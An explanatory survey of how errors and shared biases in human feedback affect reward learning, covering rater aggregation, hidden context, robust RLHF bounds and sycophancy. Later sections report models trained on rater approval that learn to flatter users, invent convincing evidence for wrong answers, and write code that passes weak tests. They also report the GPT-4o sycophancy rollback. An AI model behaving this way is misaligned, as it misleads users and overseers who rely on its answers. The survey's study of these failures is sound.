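The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. If the observer makes a favourite machine fail repeatedly, a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. Biechy and colleagues proved that the observer can identify the bias as reliably as it wants if the run of failures is long enough. In simulations, telling the two kinds of user apart about 95% of the time took 27 rounds when users chose freely and 16 when the observer also forced them to keep choosing the machine.

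The proof assumes that the observer knows the user's initial beliefs, how the user explores, and exactly what form the bias might take. It also requires the user to already be very confident in the machine. Forced failures don't reveal every bias. A user who misses some wins but always recognises losses sees the failures just as an unbiased user would. Nobody knows yet whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

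The researchers write that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that designers should never fabricate results. If a trainer believes a robot is good at a task, a designer could instead show real recordings of the robot, with several failures among the successes, and check whether the trainer praises it less.

### How detailed should the model be?

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that models of trainers need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Trainers also learn and get tired. A later framework by Metz and colleagues includes the trainer's knowledge and exhaustion in the state in which they give feedback.

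People who are still learning the task are a particular problem for the Boltzmann model, because a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to know the exact value of every option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this point and shows that if an observer assumes only that a learner eventually does as well as possible, the learner's behaviour reveals the preferred action in each situation but not how the others rank. A model that fits the individual might do better. The one in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) allows for consistent personal errors and adapts to a person within a short episode. It predicted people's behaviour better than the standard model, but the paper didn't test whether it also infers rewards better.

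The evidence about how people give feedback supports Lindner and El-Assady's description, but they concede that simple models make learning more tractable. Suppose a designer wants a separate β for each of ten trainers, four kinds of task and three stages of a session. That is 120 parameters. At 20 calibration answers each, the trainers would have to give 2,400 answers before the agent learned anything about what they want. The estimates would still be rough. If a person's true β is 1 and each question has a gap of 1, 20 comparisons will typically give an estimate between about 0.5 and 1.6.

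Random errors also do limited damage under a simple model with a low β, because the agent remains uncertain and keeps requesting feedback. For most projects, it therefore seems best to start with one β for each type of feedback, measure it on a few known tasks, and round the result down.

A low β doesn't protect the agent from a recurring bias, because it only increases the number of wrong answers needed to make the agent sure of the wrong hypothesis. The known tasks also show whether a trainer's mistakes mostly go the same way. If a trainer rewards steps away from a goal that the designer has set, the designer can add that habit to the model or explain the task again, and neither requires a complete theory of how people make mistakes.

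## How should feedback from several trainers be combined?

A designer with several trainers can ask them all the same question and compare their answers. Averaging the answers removes disagreement caused by some trainers' mistakes, but it destroys information the agent needs if the trainers disagree because they want different things. The designer can't tell which is happening from the rate of disagreement alone.

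### What 73% agreement can mean

OpenAI used the judgements of about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), two contractors who compared the same answers agreed 72.6% of the time.

If every question has one right answer and raters make independent mistakes, the formula for one person's repeated verdicts also works for two raters. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, each is right with a probability C of about 0.84, and a majority of three such raters is right 93% of the time (3C² − 2C³).

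Other causes could produce the same agreement rate. Perhaps all raters give the same wrong answer to one question in five and are right 78% of the time on the rest. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of raters prefer a formal tone and 16% a casual one.

| Cause of disagreement | One rater | Majority of three | Very many raters | Same rater asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 84% right | 93% right | 100% right | agrees 73% of the time |
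| One question in five misleads everyone | 62% right | 70% right | 80% right | agrees 73% of the time |
| Two groups with different tastes | right for their own group | larger group wins 93% of the time | larger group always wins | always agrees |

The last column suggests a simple test of why raters disagree. If raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, they are probably making mistakes. If they contradict only each other, they probably differ in taste or have fixed habits. The test can't detect an error that all the raters share.

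*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, gives some evidence that many disagreements are mistakes. Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A large gain was unlikely, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If everyone's mistakes were independent, the majority should match a researcher about 79% of the time, which is close to the actual 77%. When the researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed in about 95% of cases. This suggests that one of them had often missed something, although people can also give way in a discussion.

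Some disagreements are harder to settle. For one post about wedding planning, four raters chose a summary that gave the gist but included a false statement, and three chose an accurate one that left out most of the story. The raters may all have understood both summaries but weighed accuracy and completeness differently.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. The raters in *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% about which was less harmful. In *HREF* (2024), agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task, although every rater had a degree and an approval rating above 99%.

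Comparing agreement within and between groups of trainers can expose a bias. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired raters chose the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with the raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The raters had probably understood the task differently from the researchers.

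To save money, both InstructGPT and the summary project usually collected one answer per comparison. This is reasonable when mistakes are random, because the reward model averages over similar comparisons. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't improve the summary project's reward model. But with only one answer per comparison, the researchers couldn't tell which raters disagreed, so they drew 10–20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool.

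### Weighting raters by their record

A majority vote treats a careful rater and a careless one alike. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for medical records, and it works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
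2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no".
3. Use these rates, and how common each true answer is, to recalculate the probability of "yes" for every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of step 3 in which the weighting overturns a majority. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot's answer is faulty, and 20% of answers are faulty.

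| Rater | Says "faulty" if it is faulty | Says "faulty" if it is sound | This time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | "faulty" |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | "faulty" |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | "sound" |

faulty: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives only an 11% chance that the answer is faulty, although two of the three raters called it faulty. This is partly because faulty answers are rare, but the chance would still be 34% if they were as common as sound ones.

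The method gives no weight to a rater whose answers are unrelated to the truth, and it can use a rater who is usually wrong by reversing their answers. But it infers the truth from the raters' answers and assumes that their errors are independent. If most raters share an error, the method treats that error as the truth and rates anyone who disagrees as less reliable.

The method also treats unusual tastes as mistakes. A trainer who disagrees with the inferred truth on 80% of questions gets an estimated accuracy of 20%. Their vote for A then counts as evidence for B, at odds of four to one, whereas a majority vote would count it for A.

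Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, built reliability weighting into reinforcement learning. Several trainers say whether an action was good or bad, and the algorithm combines their answers into one reward. A trainer's trust score is

(α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

where α is the evidence that the trainer is reliable and β the evidence against. Both start at zero, so a new trainer has a score of 0.5.

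Suppose two trainers with scores of 0.6 call an action good and one with a score of 0.9 calls it bad. Multiplying probabilities, as Dawid and Skene do, gives a 20% chance that the action was good. A vote weighted by trust gives 57%. The algorithm mixes the two, and relies more on the vote while it has little evidence about the trainers. If the vote gets a weight of 0.2, the chances are 27% for good and 73% for bad, so the agent gets a negative reward. The algorithm uses the gap between these, about 0.45, as its confidence, and adds it to α for the trainer who said "bad" and to β for each of the others. The lower the confidence, the more likely the agent is to ask for feedback again when it next takes that action in the same state.

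Guo and colleagues tested the algorithm only with simulated trainers, whose errors were independent. Its combined answers were nearly always the most accurate, but a plain vote was slightly better when all trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. In a grid with cliffs, asking again when confidence was low helped agents escape loops caused by wrong feedback, and required about a tenth as many answers as asking after every action.

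### When pooling suits nobody

An office has one drinks robot and three equal-sized groups of workers. Each group values its favourite drink at 10, tepid water at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0. The workers compare pairs of drinks honestly and without mistakes, and choose at random if they value both equally. The robot learns one reward model from all their answers, with no record of who gave them.

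| Drink | Coffee group | Tea group | Juice group | Average value | Average share who prefer it to another drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 44% |
| Tea | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 44% |
| Juice | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 44% |
| Tepid water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

Two of the three groups prefer water to coffee, two prefer it to tea, and two prefer it to juice. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore scores water 0.69 above every other drink, and the robot serves tepid water to the whole office. The model predicts exactly how often each drink is preferred in every comparison, so neither more data nor a test on new comparisons would reveal a problem.

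Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. They prove that the usual method ranks options by Borda count when every pair of options is equally likely to be compared. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others. It reflects how many people prefer an option but not how strongly they prefer it.

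Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants, 80% of them from well-off families. Suppose that mentioning a grant for poorer students makes an answer 1 point worse for a well-off applicant and 20 points better for a poor one. Mentioning the grant then makes the answer 3.2 points better on average, but 80% of the feedback is against it. The researchers prove that no method based on comparisons alone can always recover the average value.

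Asking for scores would put coffee ahead of water, but people use scales differently, and averaging scores gives the most influence to whoever claims the strongest feelings. Comparisons can also reward dishonesty. Suppose three people in an office of five rank coffee first, tea second and water last, while the other two rank tea first, coffee second and water last. Coffee wins with a Borda count of 80% to tea's 70%. If the two tea drinkers claim to prefer water to coffee, coffee falls to 60% and tea wins.

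When groups of trainers have different preferences, the simplest remedy is to include the user's group in the reward model's input, so that each group gets, for example, the drink it prefers. This doesn't work when everyone has to share one result, such as the office temperature, and someone has to decide whose preferences count for more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, suggests, for example, giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that group.

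If the designer doesn't know what the hidden context is, the reward model can at least show where it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

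They then tested whether the models preferred harmful answers to safe ones, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts. One of the new models did so for 32.1% when using its average score, but for 13.4% when using the bottom 1% of each answer's score range. In the office example, this pessimistic method would favour tepid water, because nobody rates it at zero. The method makes sense when one group's objection should count as a veto.

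### Limits on how wrong the feedback can be

Two papers from 2026 assume a limit on the total error in the feedback and work out how well an agent can then learn. In Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, an agent makes K attempts at a task. After each one, M sources say whether it was better than an attempt by a fixed reference policy. If an ideal judge would prefer the agent's attempt with probability 0.7 and a source does so with probability 0.8, the source has deviated by 0.1. The paper assumes that each source's deviations total at most ω over all K attempts and that the sources' random errors are independent.

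The regret here is the total amount by which the agent's chance of beating the reference policy falls short of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps it to

√(K/M) + ω

and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. More sources reduce the first term, which comes from random error, but not the second.

With 10,000 attempts, four sources and an ω of 10, the formula gives 50 + 10 = 60. An algorithm that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can have a regret of about ω√K, which is 1,000 here. The new algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still very uncertain, because a wrong answer would have the most influence there. Adding sources helps little once √(K/M) falls to about ω, which happens at around 100 sources if ω is 10 and at only four if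 ω is 50.

However, a source with a constant deviation of 0.1 has an ω of 1,000 after 10,000 attempts and 2,000 after 20,000. Because ω grows in proportion to K, the agent may keep losing 0.1 per attempt indefinitely. The guarantee is useful for errors that are rare or that fade, but not for a lasting habit such as praising every step on the path.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers a single source of feedback and an attacker who can reverse up to C of its answers. The designer must know an upper limit on C. The agent tries to improve the average result of its worst attempts, such as the worst 20%, which suits a robot whose rare falls matter more than its usual performance. A wrong answer about a rare disaster matters much more under this goal. Compared with ordinary training, focusing on the worst 20% multiplies the random-error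 part of the paper's regret limit by about 2.2 and the part due to reversed answers by 5.

In small simulations with 6,000 attempts and 20 reversed answers, giving less weight to uncertain comparisons roughly halved the regret, compared with a method that allowed for corrupted answers but weighted every answer equally. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had even lower regret, but with 80 reversed answers, its estimated range for the reward excluded the true value at some point in every run.

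Those 80 answers are only 1.3% of the total, whereas raters who are wrong 16% of the time would give 960 wrong answers. The algorithm can treat independent mistakes as ordinary noise, so they needn't count towards C. But if the 960 mistakes share a cause, they count towards C and the guarantee becomes very weak.

### Errors that a workforce shares

Raters who work for the same company often share instructions, deadlines and software, any of which can lead them to make the same errors. For example, InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions. Its developers suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

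The developers also trained reward models on four groups of raters at a time and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So the preferences carried over well to new raters, but this would also happen if all the raters had learned the same wrong rule.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report by the news site 404 Media, says that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating answers to real ChatGPT prompts. They read a prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. If two raters disagree, their summaries could help a designer see whether they understood the request differently.

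Pay and speed requirements can also lead raters to make the same errors. *RMB* paid its raters by the number of answers, which rewards haste. The summary project paid by the hour but kept only raters who met a minimum speed. Raters in a hurry probably judge by whatever is quickest to notice, which may be the same thing for all of them.

Some raters save time by letting an AI answer for them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who were fired for this. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but Cox gives no overall rate. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable. A critique written by a chatbot may contain such clues, but when a rater only chooses between two answers, reviewers have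 little to check except speed.

Raters who use the same chatbot make the same mistakes. Suppose independent raters and the chatbot are each right 84% of the time, and 30% of raters copy the chatbot. Agreement between raters rises from 73% to 75%, while the accuracy of a majority of three falls from 93% to 91%. With very many raters, the independent ones can still outvote the copiers when the chatbot is wrong, as long as fewer than about 40% of raters copy it. Above that, the majority is right only as often as the chatbot. The Dawid-Skene method could make this worse by treating the copiers' agreement as a sign of reliability.

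Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. The contractor is probably right if only a few people do it. If 1% of raters always reversed their choices, average accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point.

Raters who copy a chatbot are a greater danger because they make the same errors as each other. To find them, a designer could mix in questions that have known answers and that popular chatbots get wrong. A rater who makes the same mistakes as a chatbot on many of these questions is probably copying it. The designer would need new questions whenever the chatbots improved.

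## What happens when a language model is trained on biases its raters share?

Agreement checks can miss a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such a bias can come from raters' working conditions. It can also come from common tastes, since many people like answers that are long, confident or in agreement with them. These preferences are often slight, but they can still change a language model a great deal, because the reward model learns them from the raters' comparisons and training then favours the answers whose scores they raise most.

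### How selection enlarges a bias

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. A language model agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. The quality of the writing varies evenly between 0 and 10, whether or not the answer agrees. The raters slightly like agreement, so the reward model has learned to use

score = quality + 1 if the answer agrees

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how often that answer agrees with the user. In the last column, all the answers are good, with quality between 8 and 10.

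| Answers written (n) | Quality from 0 to 10 | Quality from 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 26% | 47% |
| 16 | 42% | 85% |
| 64 | 78% | 99.9% |

When quality runs from 0 to 10, each answer has a 2% chance of agreeing and scoring above 10. Among 64 answers, there is a 73% chance that at least one does. An agreeing answer then always wins, because a correction can't score above 10. The bonus matters more in the last column because the answers differ less in quality. The growth in the share of winning answers that agree also depends on quality having a maximum. If a few answers were far better than the rest (an exponential distribution with the same spread as the 0-to-10 case), that share would level off at 26%.

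Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(strength × bonus), where strength increases as the penalty weakens. With a bonus of 1, agreement rises from 20% to 40% at a strength of 1, and to 83% at a strength of 3.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that both methods make a behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. They also show that training has little to amplify if the model almost never agreed with mistakes beforehand. To see how often agreement is over-represented among high-scoring answers, they had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n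 sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

### Early evidence of flattery, length and persuasion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices. Raters favoured truthful answers, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

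In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Best-of-n sampling with this reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against it increased two, including repeating a user's mistakes.

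Length was another early concern. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that, across three datasets, training on human feedback relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. This casts doubt on some of the apparent gains in quality, because a rater who likes long answers will rate a model higher just for writing more.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes too hard on an imperfect reward model. Labels from people would have cost too much, so a large reward model took their place and its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. The researchers measured drift as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the original's. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

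R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Meanwhile, the score from the smaller model keeps rising.

Noise alone needn't cause this fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the true score would rise more slowly than the learned one but would never drop. Such errors waste some of the optimisation, but to make a model worse, errors must have some other pattern, such as a bias towards certain answers. In this experiment the errors came from the smaller reward models, since the labels followed the large model exactly.

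In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The question-answering model learned from one of two reward models, and the programming model earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

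| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests the students tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy.

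### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

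Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so anything that made users like a bad answer would improve the test results as well as the reward.

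OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

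Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially biased toward agreement because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that prompt writers reward agreement more than independent raters do because they are more likely to share any misconception in the prompt.

### Limits on drift and fresh feedback

A penalty for drift doesn't tell a designer how far a model can safely move. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, and at any given distance the true score was no better than without it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the distance should depend on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a drift limit of K, measured as KL divergence, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

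√min(log M, K)

The limit on drift should therefore rise with log M. Drift beyond it brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Extra data also helps slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Over that range, the formula explained about 95–99% of the variation in the best score reached, although log M without the square root fitted nearly as well.

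This study used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and again treated its scores as the truth. If real raters share a bias, a model trained on more of their comparisons learns that bias more precisely. Limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point restrains the bias's growth, but also preserves biases the starting model already had. Claude 2, for example, was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

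New comparisons of the model's current answers correct the reward model where it has had to extrapolate, as they did for Christiano and colleagues' game-playing agents. But raters may find the newer answers harder to judge, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, and a reward model trained on these later judgements would learn from many more approvals of wrong answers. The new raters should therefore probably have more time or help than the first ones did. OpenAI also used fresh feedback, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it seems to have made GPT-4o worse.

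### Correcting for length, style and agreement

If raters overvalue a known feature, a designer can correct the reward for it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures stylistic features by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest correlation among the methods compared. Most of the correlation remained, though some of it may be justified because a complete answer often needs more words.

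Attempts to correct a bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, comparing a wrong answer with either a concise or a padded correct one. An older model favoured padding. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove the preference for length, and those models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty.

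The researchers corrected for length bias by finding the average difference between a reward model's internal activity for long and short answers, then removing that component before the model gave a score. This reduced the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. In a separate maths test, best-of-n accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because removing agreement with users who were wrong also removed agreement with those who were right.

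Correcting one bias can increase another, an effect that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call "reward bias substitution" in their 2026 paper of the same name. They trained a small language model with and without a length penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
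| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, and accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not fall. But the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions, perhaps because leaving out expressions of doubt is an easy way to save words.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, so the designer has to examine what the newly trained model writes and measure several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

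A designer could also directly penalise the model for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate. For reinforcement learning in the opening example, that penalty is 1, the same size as the bonus. They haven't tested the penalty in training. Applying it would require software that detects both the user's mistake and the model's agreement, and the model could learn forms of agreement that the software misses.

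### Written criteria and AI critics

A designer can write down what "better" means and have people or an AI judge apply the criteria, instead of just asking which answer is better. Written criteria can overrule raters' habits, but they add the biases of whoever writes them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

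Researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each one, they trained a small language model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained with neutral criteria. The gap had been only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. A designer can find and delete a written criterion about contentious corrections much more easily than they can remove a habit shared by 40 raters.

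An AI critic points out possible errors and leaves the decision to the rater. This should help most with mistakes that people miss because they lack time or expertise. But Wen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most research on such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on raters' approval encourages.

Suppose raters approve 48% of wrong programs, and a critic independently finds the fault in 60% of them and always convinces the rater. Approval of wrong programs then falls to 19%. The critic has missed the fault in every wrong program that is still approved, so all raters who use it share its blind spots, and further training will favour programs whose faults the critic misses. A designer could look for these faults by giving some raters a different critic and others none.

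### Waiting for the result, or checking it

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), a user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product, and a simulation shows whether the product meets the user's needs. A person or another language model gives feedback only after that. A user who is wrongly told that a camera is waterproof may praise the chatbot when buying the camera, but not after water damages it.

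Delayed judgement reduces the reward for raising false hopes, but it introduces errors from the simulation and some luck, since good advice can turn out badly. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI planned to use, is a weaker version of the same idea, because people can stay satisfied for years with a mistaken belief that has never caused them visible trouble.

Where software can verify an answer, it can replace the rater's opinion. Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But the reward that had produced misleading programs was also an automatic check, and it ran only the two simplest of about 34 tests per problem. An automatic check therefore removes the influence of the rater's tastes, but any gaps in its tests introduce errors into the reward.

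### Does the problem grow with capability?

Raters' preference for agreement seems weak, which is the strongest reason to think the problem is manageable. In three large sets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that the preferred answers were more emotionally validating and less direct, but didn't differ in how they handled the user's framing of the problem.

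Some current models rarely give unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 prompts designed to elicit it, and the models did so at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Reward models have also improved. In Fein and colleagues' tests, four newer ones sided with a wrong user 24–58% of the time on questions they otherwise got right, compared with 63% for an older one. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one didn't over-optimise more.

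Even a weak preference could grow large during reinforcement learning, though. In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap corresponds to a bonus of about 0.35 for the more agreeable answer. If the same bonus applied to agreeing with a user's mistakes, reinforcement learning with a strength of 5 would raise that agreement from 20% to 60%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these comparisons, so they didn't measure how much the preference would grow.

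One reason to expect the problem to grow with capability is that raters can't check some answers. Sharma and colleagues found that people chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, and Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators got worse at spotting errors after the models were trained. More capable models take on work that fewer people can judge, so more of their reward may depend on how convincing they are. If their answers also become closer in quality, a small bias will decide more comparisons, as in the last column of the best-of-n table.

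The optimistic view seems right about flattery and length, which developers can measure and have already reduced. Those results are weak evidence about persuasive errors, because each test of sycophancy depended on someone knowing that the user was wrong. The direct evidence on persuasion comes from models with 7 billion parameters and raters with limited time, so the size of the effect in today's much stronger models is uncertain. A developer could estimate it by having experts recheck a sample of approved answers from each new model, without a time limit. If the share of wrong answers in the sample rises from one model to the next, raters are becoming less able to catch the models' errors.

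## How should an agent learn from a person who takes over?

Raters judge behaviour after it has happened, which is too late to stop a robot from dropping a plate. A trainer can instead tell the robot what to do next or take the controls. These signals carry more information than praise or blame, but they also contain errors, because people give bad advice, step in late, and hide the consequences of the robot's mistakes by fixing them.

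### Telling the agent what to do

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, had 24 people each train two agents by voice. Each agent had to find an injured person in a video game and take them to an exit while avoiding radiation. One agent used Policy Shaping to learn from criticism and praise. The other took advice limited to the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". According to Krening's 2018 preprint of the same work, the participants included a piano teacher and a lawyer, and none was an expert in machine learning.

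People found the agent that took advice to be less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer about how it used their instructions than the agent that took verdicts of good or bad. They also finished training it sooner, and it earned more reward, although the number of instructions they gave the two agents did not differ significantly. Advice has an advantage here because a choice among four directions can carry twice as much information as a verdict.

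But the two agents also differed in how they responded. The one that took advice obeyed at once, kept going in that direction for a while, and followed the same advice whenever it returned to those squares. When Krening and Feigh set each instruction to last five steps, a simulated teacher got the agent through the task with just "down" and "right". Criticism only adjusted the Policy Shaping agent's probabilities, so people may not have seen any effect. Krening and Feigh found that people's frustration depended on whether the agent acted on instructions immediately and whether it made them feel powerless. An agent that responded visibly to criticism might therefore narrow the gap.

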